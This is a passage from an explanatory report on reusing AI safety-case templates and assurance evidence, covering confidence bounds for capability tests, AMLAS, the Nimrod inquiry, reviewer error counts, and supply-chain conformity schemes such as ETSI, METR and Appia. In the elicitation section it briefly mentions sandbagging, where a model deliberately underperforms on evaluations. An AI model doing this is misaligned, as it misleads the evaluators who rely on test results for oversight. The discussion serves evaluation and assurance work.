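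(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.9%, just below the 5% threshold, so the result narrowly supports the claim. The evaluator needed at least 59 clean runs to get below that threshold.

If the model succeeds once, the evaluator has to add the chance of exactly one success:

(1 − *p*)^60 + 60*p*(1 − *p*)^59 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.077

The bound is now about 7.7%, so the claim fails, even though the model succeeded in only 1.7% of the runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would produce at most one success in about 19% of such tests, so the result is too weak to rule that rate out.

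Extending the test only after seeing a success gives the model a second chance to pass. The developer may be tempted to do this because one success in 93 runs would have been enough to pass if the evaluator had planned 93 runs from the start. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing the 60-run test, but a 7.3% chance if the evaluator adds 33 runs whenever the first 60 contain exactly one success.

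A small test can also reject a model that should pass. If the true rate is 1%, the model has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 runs. Planning 93 runs and allowing one success reduces the chance of wrongly failing it to about 24%. More runs would reduce that chance further but make the test more expensive.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Sixty attempts at one task can support a claim about that task, but they provide little evidence about other weaknesses in other programs. Someone also has to explain why a 5% success rate would be acceptable, because the calculation can't justify that choice. If the true rate is 4.9%, an attacker with unlimited attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent tries.

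The bound also doesn't show that the task is a good proxy. The model might handle the planted kind of weakness badly but find real ones more easily. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure may have an incentive to choose tasks like this. They suggest checking the choice with baseline experiments, expert judgement and outside validation, which belong in the side-claim about the proxy and not in the statistics.

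The evaluator must also have drawn out the model's full capabilities, a process called elicitation. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until further effort brings little improvement. Fine-tuning also offers some evidence against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. If the evaluator made all 60 runs with one poor prompt, the 4.9% bound applies only to the model with that prompt. Well-resourced attackers may have better training examples than the evaluator, and Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting a stricter threshold.

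The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's criterion that the assistant hand over at least 99 in 100 urgent cases. If the assistant misses five of the 500 scripts, it scores exactly 99%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 2.1%. The hospital could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% only if the assistant missed no more than one script.

The 95% confidence reported in the tender study may be wrong, depending on how inconsistency was measured. If each of the 200 tenders was counted as either consistent or inconsistent, and the threshold was a cap on the rate, the AI-human pairs would miss it, because a rate of 2.8% would have an upper bound slightly above 5%. The reported confidence could still be right if inconsistency was measured more finely, for example with several scores per tender.

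### Starting from hazards: AMLAS and the BIG argument

Researchers at the University of York start with the hazards of a system in its setting, whereas Goemans and colleagues start with what a model can do in any setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version of York's method for machine learning, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

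AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. Suppose the assistant's vendor trains a small separate model, a classifier, to flag urgent messages. In the first stage, the team works out what happens to a patient if the classifier misses an urgent message. It then turns the hospital's safety requirement into a requirement for the classifier, such as a maximum miss rate that also covers misspelt messages. The third stage covers the training and test data, which should include enough misspellings. The team next justifies how it trained the classifier, verifies it on messages that were not in the training data, and finally checks that it still meets the hospital's requirement inside the working assistant.

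Each stage has an argument pattern in GSN, and the team fills in the blanks with the requirements, datasets and test reports it produced. If verification shows that the classifier fails on messages about children, the team can return to the data stage and collect more of them. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, so the team still has to judge whether a pattern's reasoning fits its system.

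AMLAS is the most established of the methods compared here. Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, and say that it has supported policy and industry guidance, including for defence. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), a conference programme entry, lists a talk by a Thales safety engineer on aligning the assurance of naval imaging systems with AMLAS. These reports are good evidence that practitioners find the method usable, but not that it prevents accidents. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on traditional machine learning rather than large language models, so it would suit the vendor's classifier better than the chatbot.

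For the whole service, the hospital could use the balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument from *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which links four modules. The ethics module covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and how the owner justifies trade-offs. The system module covers hazards, human oversight and what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions. The other two modules sit below these. One is for models with a specific purpose and uses AMLAS, and the other is for general-purpose models and covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The links allow a reader to trace a test result up to the harm the test is meant to help prevent.

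One example is a model that recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug can harm the heart or disrupt blood pressure. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers turned this hazard into a training requirement by penalizing such changes, and the retrained model recommended them in 8% of cases. The choice of top claim matters here because the retrained model is a large improvement on the original but would still fail a claim to be no worse than clinicians on this measure.

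The BIG argument is less mature than AMLAS. The paper takes its examples from a dressing robot, a wildfire-detecting satellite and other systems, but does not follow any single system through all four modules. Habli and colleagues write that case studies are urgently needed, and that arguments for general-purpose models have not yet been independently scrutinised.

### Tools for ethics and for vehicles

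A hospital whose main concern is fairness might start with the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source web tool from the UK's Alan Turing Institute for building and sharing assurance cases about goals such as fairness and explainability. The platform follows an approach by Burr and Leslie, which Habli and colleagues describe as a bottom-up alternative to their own ethics argument. It helps a team write and discuss its argument, but the team still has to find the evidence.

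*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) presents a more specialised option for developers of self-driving vehicles, the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. It grew out of several years of work with the vehicle industry and combines strategies, argument templates and other guidance. A vehicle safety case has to cover technical standards, regulation, cybersecurity and ethics, and a general AI template would leave much of that to the developer. But much of the vehicle framework would be irrelevant to a hospital chatbot.

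### Choosing and combining

| Framework | Best suited to | Terms | Maturity and known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO-led framework | Systems with a human or older system to compare against, especially if they change often | Free to read | New; one published application, on synthetic tenders |
| Cyber inability template | Models that lack a dangerous skill | Free to read | Proof of concept |
| AMLAS | A trained component with a narrow task | Creative Commons licence on the 2025 paper | In print since 2021; applications in several industries |
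| BIG argument | A whole service that needs several linked arguments | Free to read | Outline with partial examples |
| Turing platform | Ethical goals, and teams that want a shared drafting tool | Open-source software | Working tool |
| Open Autonomy framework | Self-driving vehicles | Free to read | Developed with the vehicle industry |

If the table lists a framework only as free to read, a company should check the document's licence before copying its diagrams or wording into a commercial product.

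The engineer could combine templates, using the marginal-risk pattern for her comparison with the switchboard, AMLAS for the vendor's classifier, and the BIG argument to connect both to staffing and fairness. But she would have to reconcile the parts herself, because CSIRO's framework uses CAE while the York methods use GSN, and "acceptable" might mean no worse than the switchboard in one part and below a fixed miss rate in another. If the switchboard misses three urgent cases in 100 and the classifier's limit is one in 100, an assistant that misses two would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

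## Reviewing a reused safety case: how templates fail

The engineer's finished case now goes to a reviewer, who has to decide whether the hospital can rely on it. The template lets him see at once whether she left any blanks. But a careless author can also fill in every blank and produce a case with the same tidy outline as a good one, so the reviewer has to compare the contents with the service the hospital actually runs. Most of the mistakes he is looking for are familiar from aviation and nuclear power, and one aircraft accident is especially well documented.

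### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, completed by 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the review, writes in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were working as designed. The duct dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989, so the people who wrote the safety case had years of experience to draw on.

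*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, describes how three organisations missed the danger. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct fire hazard was in both groups. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

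The safety case also contained plain factual errors. It relied on a fire detection and suppression system in a part of the aircraft that had neither. It stated that the duct was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, although the review found about 30 such leaks in 1988 alone.

Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which had reduced the safety case to paperwork. He did not blame a reusable template, so the accident is not evidence that templates are dangerous. But he did complain that military safety cases tended to follow the same repetitive, mechanical format. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017)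 described the result as a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. A template could easily encourage that culture, since much of its text is already written.

### How many faults reviewers find

One accident can't show how common such faults are. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues counted reasoning errors in three industrial safety cases. They chose these three from eight public cases because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two reviewers read each case separately, then agreed which of their objections were sound.

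| Safety case | Errors found by reviewer A | By reviewer B | By both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European air traffic as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The small overlap matters to anyone who relies on a single reviewer. It overstates the disagreement in the first case, because reviewer A stopped marking a repeated error after the first few instances. But even there, each reviewer found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language, and none of them matched.

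The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many errors both reviewers missed. In the third case, B found 4 of A's 10 errors, or 40%. If B was equally likely to find any error, the 8 he found would be about 40% of all the errors, so there would be about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about 6 would remain. If some errors are hard for everybody to see, the true number is higher.

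The study covered three cases picked for readability, so it cannot give a general error rate. Both air traffic cases were preliminary, and the reviewers read only their diagrams. Greenwell and colleagues did not assess whether the systems were safe, so the study shows that flawed arguments get published but not that they cause accidents.

There is even less evidence for AI, with seemingly no comparable count of errors in AI safety cases, with or without templates. The 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed show what authors tend to leave out, but not how often an omission led someone to approve an unsafe system. There isn't yet enough data to tell whether templates prevent more errors than they introduce.

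### Copied text and borrowed settings

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors about "cut and paste" safety cases, which contain so much detail that readers cannot find the main claims. The Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises a related warning by Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind structured safety arguments. Kelly wrote that organisations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because authors may be forcing their problems into an already accepted structure.

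Ten hospitals using the same assistant should have similar safety cases, so similarity alone is weak evidence of careless copying. Stronger evidence would be another hospital's name, a department the hospital doesn't have, or a paragraph that nobody on the team can explain. The reviewer can compare the finished case with the blank template, pick several passages that the engineer left unchanged, and ask her why each is true at this hospital and what would make it false.

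A well-written passage can also accurately describe the wrong place. The Nimrod safety case made this mistake about the duct, and any crew member could have corrected it. Haddon-Cave found that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the original safety case existed, and that it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

The reviewer should therefore be suspicious if no nurse or receptionist helped to write or check the hospital's case. He can test the setting by sending a message about chest pain at nine in the evening and following the alert to see who answers. SCSC advises authors to justify any differences between the setting their evidence came from and the one their claim covers. An engineer borrowing a case could list those differences, such as staffing hours, patients' languages and the alert software, and for each one either explain why it is harmless or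 provide a test that deals with it.

### Missing hazards

A template usually comes with the hazards its author thought of. Kelly's warning about routine safety cases also applies to templates, because people find it easy to confine their thinking to what is already on the page. One sign of this is a claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported only by a pointer to the hazard log, because that claim would be true even if the log were empty.

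Greenwell and colleagues call a similar mistake "arguing from ignorance". The safety case author claims there are no other hazards because nobody has evidence of any. This argument is acceptable if the author can describe a thorough search that found none. The reviewer should ask who searched, where they looked and when they stopped. Better still, the reviewer can write a separate list of hazards before reading the author's, and then compare the two.

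Incident records are a good place to start. Another Nimrod had suffered a ruptured hot-air duct in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". It was also known from service that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the aircraft and seep inside. The hospital's equivalents are complaints about the telephone switchboard and reports from other hospitals that use the assistant.

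Hazards between the parts of a system are easy to miss because each part may have a sound argument of its own. The argument in the European air traffic case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, but it did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to another in the next region. An engineer who joins several templates can make the same mistake, so the reviewer should follow a single patient's message across every boundary. ONR describes a related mistake, which is to treat an earthquake and a tsunami as separate hazards although one can cause the other. At the hospital, a network failure could stop both the assistant's alerts and the telephones meant to replace them.

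### Evidence that fits the blank

An author who sees an empty box labelled "evidence" may attach whatever she already has. The safety case for flying aircraft closer together included the claim that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. The claim had four supporting statements, but only one concerned validity. The other three showed that aspects of the training had been specified, which could also be true of a bad course.

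The hospital's engineer might support the claim that "a nurse answers every handover within a minute" with certificates showing that the nurses attended a course on the alert software. To catch this mismatch, the reviewer can cover the claim, read the evidence and write down the strongest conclusion it supports. If he writes "the nurses know how to use the software", the claim about speed still needs evidence.

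He should also ask which results the engineer left out. SCSC wants assurance work to be broad enough to include a search for counter-evidence, and a folder in which every test succeeds suggests that nobody looked for any. ONR is similarly wary of expert judgement because it finds that experts usually support the claim without calling for further work. It also warns about authors who make unsupported assumptions and treat them as fact in later sections. In its example, authors assume early on that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and nobody checks the distance.

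Sometimes the author has little choice because she started after the design was final. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic" safety case, in which the author admits that something doesn't quite work and then explains why this is acceptable. If the hospital has already signed the contract and announced a launch date, the reviewer should look closely at any such explanation.

### When an inability argument expires

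A premise in a safety case may no longer be true by the time somebody relies on it. ONR often sees safety cases for ageing plants that describe the plant as it was built, without later wear and modifications. Industrial plant usually ages over decades, but a claim about what AI models cannot do may become false within months.

The cyber inability template of Goemans and colleagues depends on such a claim. An inability argument cannot rely on safeguards, so evaluators must switch off the filters that block dangerous requests before testing a new model. Suppose that in three runs out of ten, the model then completes a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software or services that the victim depends on.

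This hypothetical test wouldn't measure how much the model helps a novice, which is what the template's worked example measures. But if a model can carry out such an attack itself, its developer can't argue that it lacks the skill. The developer would have to argue from control or trustworthiness instead, and either is probably harder to show than a string of failed attempts. Developers of the most capable models will probably reach this point first.

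The faster AI progresses, the sooner old test results become outdated. If, for example, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and a developer could not reuse last year's inability case for this year's model without repeating the tests. Even an unchanged model may become more capable when someone gives it better tools.

Inability arguments may still work for small or deliberately limited models that fall well short of the threshold even when evaluators try hard to draw out their capabilities. The argument is easy to make for the vendor's classifier, which can only label a message urgent or not urgent. Small open-weight models need a wider margin because outsiders can train them further.

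If the assistant runs on a leading commercial model, the hospital shouldn't assume that the model lacks cyber skills. The hospital may still be able to argue that the assistant cannot reach medical records, but this premise depends on the access controls working, so the review should include an attempt to break through them.

Undated evidence, a model name without a version number, and phrases such as "current models cannot" are signs that a premise may no longer be true. The reviewer can mark every premise that could become false over time, find the date of the supporting test, and ask for whichever relevant test takes the least work to be rerun on the version in use.

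### One omission in ten safety cases

A reused template also creates a risk that no single hospital's reviewer can see. Suppose, for illustration, that ten hospitals each need a safety case, and any template has a 10% chance of missing a particular serious hazard. The hospitals could write ten templates independently or share one. Assume for now that nobody notices a gap while filling in a template.

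| | Ten separate templates | One shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty cases | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one case is faulty | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The expected number of faulty cases is 10 × 0.1 = 1 whether the hospitals share a template or use separate ones. With a shared template, all ten cases fail if its one author misses the hazard, whereas with separate templates ten independent authors would all have to miss it, which has a probability of 0.1^10. A regulator might reasonably prefer separate templates, since ten simultaneous failures could overwhelm those responding and would leave no hospital with a sound case for the others to copy.

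Sharing also concentrates the reviewing, however. Suppose each hospital appoints one reviewer, who has a 20% chance of spotting the gap if there is one. If the ten reviewers work independently on the shared template, the chance that the gap exists and they all miss it is:

0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.011

The risk falls from 10% to about 1%, and the expected number of faulty cases falls from 1 to about 0.11. With separate templates and one reviewer each, the expected number would fall only to 0.8. Sharing therefore leaves far fewer faulty cases on average, provided that any reviewer who finds the gap reports it and all ten hospitals correct their cases.

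Real reviewers are unlikely to be this independent. They may have taken the same courses, and they all read the same template, which directs their attention to the hazards its author included. Later reviewers may check less carefully when they see earlier signatures. The developer may also be paying them. Three organisations handled the Nimrod safety case, but the extra signatures added little checking because the project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and QinetiQ did not read them at all.

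A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all gaps are invisible to anyone with the reviewers' shared training, while each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting the other half. The average reviewer still finds 20% of gaps, as before. But the chance that the template has a gap and all ten miss it is now:

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10) ≈ 0.050

That is almost five times the earlier figure. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same training would leave it at 5%, but adding one with a different background might reduce it.

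### Defeaters, reviewers and revision

Requiring a safety case to include reasons it might be wrong can make reviewers look beyond the template. Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes these reasons, called defeaters, an explicit part of the argument. The author or reviewer attaches a doubt to the step it threatens. After someone investigates the doubt, the author refutes it with evidence, changes the argument, or keeps it visible as a residual doubt that the decision-maker must accept or reject. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

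One doubt concerns patients who describe a heart attack as indigestion. The engineer finds no such messages among the 500 scripts, so the vendor writes and runs 60 more scripts that include them. If the assistant misses four of these, the engineer has to narrow the claim or ask for a fix, whereas the original score would have stood if no one had written the doubt down.

Haddon-Cave wanted a similar change of attitude and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). ONR's maxim for its inspectors is "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". Defeaters make the maxim easier to apply, but there is no standard way to search for them. A list of defeaters copied from a template could also become just more blanks to fill in, so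 the reviewer should expect at least some defeaters specific to this hospital.

Independent review is more useful when reviewers take different approaches. One could check the argument against the template, another could work from incident reports without seeing the template, and a third could try to make the assistant fail. Each should write down their findings before reading anyone else's. Kelly also points out that reviewing takes a different skill from writing, and that organisations often overlook it. A hospital with one good safety engineer may need to bring in a reviewer from elsewhere.

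A safety case needs a rule for when to recheck its premises, because they can expire. British nuclear operators must review their safety cases periodically as a condition of their licences. For an AI system, periodic review alone is too slow, because the vendor may replace the model the day after a review. The engineer's list of triggers, such as a new model version or shorter desk hours, covers changes at her own hospital. She also needs to hear about faults that other people find in the template, so the template's owner has to keep version numbers and a list of users to warn.

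Lee and colleagues propose a registry that would store verified safety cases and let oversight bodies compare systems and trace changes. If each entry also recorded the template version, a reviewer who found a missing hazard in one hospital's safety case could identify other hospitals that had copied the omission.

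## Reusing criteria and evidence along the supply chain

The hospital's reviewer can ask the engineer why she believes a claim, but most of her evidence came from the vendor. The vendor relied in turn on tests by the company whose language model it uses. Each firm in the chain would like to reuse an earlier firm's checks, but it can do so safely only if the earlier firm said exactly what it tested, on which version and under what conditions.

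A recruitment tool is a better example here than the appointment assistant because more firms are involved. *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes a typical chain in which one company develops a language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel software, and the employer's staff configure it. Suppose the hospital buys such a tool to rank applications for nursing jobs. If a low-ranked nurse asks why, each of the four organisations knows part of the answer.

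In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) identify supply chain dependencies as an obstacle to measuring bias in hiring and to deciding who is responsible for it. The updated best practices from FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, therefore begin by setting out the separate roles of model providers, developers, deployers and end users, and how much each controls.

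### From a requirement to a record

Laws and contracts rarely state requirements in testable terms. The European standards body ETSI offers a method to make them testable in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), a specification that is free to download.

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains the steps. The provider of the AI system first collects every requirement that applies to it, from laws, standards, customers and its own policies, into one document. It then sorts them into quality dimensions such as accuracy or privacy, lists the risks under each, and chooses measurements and thresholds that software can check automatically. For the recruitment tool, one line of that work might look like this:

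| Step | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The tool must not disadvantage applicants because of their sex |
| Quality dimension | Bias avoidance |
| Risk | The tool ranks women with career breaks below equally qualified men |
| Metric | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's, each month |
| Threshold | At least 0.8, a rule of thumb that American regulators have long used |
| Record | The month's ratio, pass or fail, the model version, a link to the logs, and the person who owns the risk |

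The metric and the threshold together give an assessor a criterion. The provider's software repeats the measurement on a schedule and after events such as a model update, a change in the incoming data or an odd result. Each time, it compares logs, test results and data samples with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. If the provider fixes a fault, the next measurement shows whether the fix worked. Old reports stay on file, so a reader can follow the status over time.

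The provider can judge the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the reports and evidence, if necessary through a direct software connection. A certification body can use the same stream of evidence to keep its certificate current between annual visits. ETSI presents the method as a way to turn the abstract duties in the EU AI Act into checks that a firm can monitor continuously. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk.

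Most of the judgement goes into the translation, which automation does not improve. The ratio in the table could stay above 0.8 even if the tool ranked everyone badly. It could also be above 0.8 only because a recruiter had corrected the list before anyone calculated the ratio. The provider does this translation even when an outsider later judges the results, so a buyer should check the choice of metrics before looking at the scores.

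Frequent measurement also creates false alarms. Take an illustrative month in which 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool shortlists each applicant with the same 20% probability. The ratio will still fall below 0.8 in about 13% of such months by chance. Over a year, assuming that the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^12 ≈ 0.81

A provider that investigated every alarm would waste effort, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms. The provider could combine several months of data, but would then take longer to notice real bias. The threshold should therefore come with a minimum sample size and a rule for how to respond to one bad month.

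### An example framework for model developers

The company that trained the language model also has requirements to translate, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how it might do so. The draft takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The November 2025 version also draws on California's Senate Bill 53. METR labels each passage by origin, so a developer can see which parts come from the code, which from the Californian law, and which from METR itself.

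Successive drafts of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* show a vague requirement becoming a testable criterion. An earlier version, written before the EU had finished the code, set the danger threshold for hacking at attacks with the sophistication and scale of nation-state operations, which assessors could interpret differently. By August 2025, METR had changed the threshold to solving, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An assessor can test that, although someone still has to show that the challenges resemble real attacks. METR had warned that scores on the public benchmarks in its earlier draft don't clearly map onto real-world harm.

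The November version also specifies when the developer tests the model. The developer runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each further round of training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. The developer does a full assessment before release and, for its most capable models on the market, at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR leaves a blank for the developer to justify these choices.

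METR has put the document in the public domain, so anyone can copy and change it without asking or giving credit. However, METR does not believe that the example is state of the art, that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that it represents what METR would recommend if there were no regulatory requirements.

The recruitment vendor can reuse little of the evidence that such a framework produces. The framework always covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer also considers harms to fundamental rights when it looks for further risks, but it might reasonably conclude that a general model isn't the right place to test how a hospital ranks nurses, in which case someone further down the chain has to do it.

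### The Appia Foundation

An industry project, the Appia Foundation, aims to write criteria for every link in such a chain. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026. Appia operates under the Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation's legal structure for companies that write specifications together.

The Appia Foundation's members start from existing requirements, especially those in international ISO and IEC standards, and turn them into criteria that an assessor can judge. They are dividing the specifications into two layers. Requirements and Guidance will cover what a firm has to do, and Assessment Enablement will cover how someone checks it. The foundation says the specifications could supply the criteria for certification schemes, but it has not decided whether to run any itself. According to Clubic, the foundation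 began with a group dedicated to the EU AI Act.

The specifications will come in modules, and a firm will use only those that match its role, the part of the system it controls and the setting in which it works. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a Norwegian testing group and one of Appia's founding members, says the specifications should answer three questions: what the assessor is examining, who is responsible for which part, and what counts as good enough.

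The first question is hard to answer because "the recruitment tool" could mean the language model, the adapted version, the installed software or the whole hiring process. Appia plans a typology of components so that everyone uses the same names. ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, a proposed international standard, addresses the same problem.

The modules allow evidence pass-through, in which a downstream firm uses conformity evidence its supplier has already produced. If the model developer has shown that it meets the modules for its part, the vendor does not have to show this again. The Appia Foundation says each firm stays accountable for its own role and use. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* cites clearer, more reusable evidence from third-party checks as a reason the company helped found the project.

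The thirteen founding members come from several parts of the chain:

| Role | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Using AI in industry, networks and payments | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Supplying models, platforms and chips | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Assessing systems or supporting compliance | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insuring AI risks | Armilla AI |

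Armilla's interest is the easiest to test. It wants evidence that lets an insurer price AI risk, and if premiums eventually differ according to Appia results, that will show that insurers, who have money at stake, found the evidence useful. Job applicants have no representative in the list. Appia plans an advisory board for academia, government and civil society, but Appia's members write the specifications, and Clubic points out that many of them will have to follow the rules they are writing.

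Appia promises to make the specifications publicly available and free to use. Its FAQ doesn't name a licence, so it isn't clear whether a hospital group could change the text and republish it, as it could with METR's document. Only members take part in the drafting, but any firm can apply to join.

Conformity with the specifications will also not amount to legal compliance. The Appia Foundation calls conformity a technical result and leaves whoever imposes the obligation to decide its legal effect. The hospital's lawyers would still need to check whether the vendor's evidence satisfies the AI Act.

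Nemko Digital expected detailed specifications in August 2026, but none seems to be public as of early October. Nobody outside the working groups can yet judge whether the modules are precise enough or measure how much work the pass-through saves. The announcements are useful evidence that large firms want such a system and will publicly support it, but that is still far from having a working system.

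A project outside AI is further along. Xen is open-source software that lets several operating systems share one computer, and carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have to certify products that contain it. *Xen Project Launches Shared Functional Initiative for Safety-Critical Systems* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that three companies are contributing safety requirements, failure analyses and test tools that others can use in their own certification. Although the software is open, access to this shared safety work depends on membership, and members who pay for a new top tier can see the committee's engineering documents.

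### What the hospital can reuse

Pass-through works best for facts about a component that stay true wherever a buyer installs it. The table shows how this might apply to the recruitment tool.

| Evidence | Who has it | When the hospital can rely on it | What somebody must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the model's weights | Model developer | The developer still runs the same controls | Nothing, unless the vendor hosts its own copy |
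| Accuracy in reading CVs | Model developer | The vendor uses the model in the same way | Tests with the vendor's instructions and file formats |
| Ranking errors and bias | Vendor | The hospital's applicants resemble the test group | Tests on the hospital's own past applications |
| Limits on access to staff records | Contractor | The software and its settings are identical | An attempt to get past the limits at the hospital |
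| A recruiter reviews each rejection | Nobody upstream | Never | All of it |

The lower rows need more new work because they depend more on the hospital. They also tend to matter more, both legally and to the public, than issues such as the security of the model's weights.

Buyers can make the sorting easier by asking every supplier for the same facts. In 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute proposed this for British national security bodies that buy AI from outside firms. Suppliers would complete a standard system card covering the system's legal basis, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. An intelligence agency may not be able to tell a supplier how it plans to use a tool, so the supplier cannot test the tool in its final setting and the agency has to complete the assurance itself. The hospital doesn't need to keep its plans secret, so it can send the vendor a sample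 of its applications, with names removed, before signing a contract.

### The same component with different applicants

The following figures are illustrative. The vendor's tool misreads 1% of ordinary applications, but 20% of those that list a foreign nursing qualification. If *r* is the share of applicants with a foreign qualification, the overall failure rate is:

failure rate = (1 − *r*) × 1% + *r* × 20%

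In the vendor's test group, 2% of applicants trained abroad, so the tool fails on 0.98% + 0.4%, or about 1.4%, of applications. The hospital recruits heavily overseas, and 30% of its applicants trained abroad, so the same software fails there on 0.7% + 6%, or 6.7%, even though the vendor's report was accurate.

The average failure rate also doesn't show which applicants are most affected. Of 1,000 applications to the hospital, the tool misreads 67, and 60 of those come from nurses who trained abroad. A hospital that accepted a 6.7% failure rate would be giving one in five of the nurses who trained abroad a faulty assessment.

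Evidence is easier to reuse if the supplier reports results for each group separately. The hospital can then put its own mix of applicants into the formula. If the limit is a 2% overall failure rate, the tool meets it only where *r* is below about 5%, and the vendor can include that condition in its statement of conformity. A separate limit for each group would be better, because an overall limit doesn't protect a small group with a high failure rate.

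Separate reporting won't help much if the supplier tested too few unusual cases. A test of 1,000 applications from the vendor's usual applicants contains only 20 with foreign qualifications. If the tool misreads four of them, the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 6% to 44%. The hospital's overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about 2.4% to 14%, even if the 1% figure for ordinary applications is exact. The hospital would do better to pay for a few hundred more tests on foreign qualifications than to repeat the whole assessment.

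The calculation also assumes that each group's failure rate stays the same. The contractor might connect the tool to software that cuts off the second page of a CV, where nurses often list their qualifications. Both groups' failure rates could then rise, even though neither the tool nor the software would be faulty alone.

### Rules for combining evidence

If firms passed evidence along in a machine-readable form, software could in principle work out what it implies for the whole system. In the 2026 conference paper *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao tries to state the rules for doing this. Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework records each safety result in six fields: a name for the property, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context.

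In Zhao's example, an image classifier stays 85% accurate under one kind of attack. The context field lists the model design, the test data and the software version. The evidence field contains a link to the test log and a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from the model file that would almost certainly change if the file were altered. A downstream firm with a copy of the model can recompute the hash to check that the test result applies to that copy.

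Three kinds of rule then tell the software what to do with these records.

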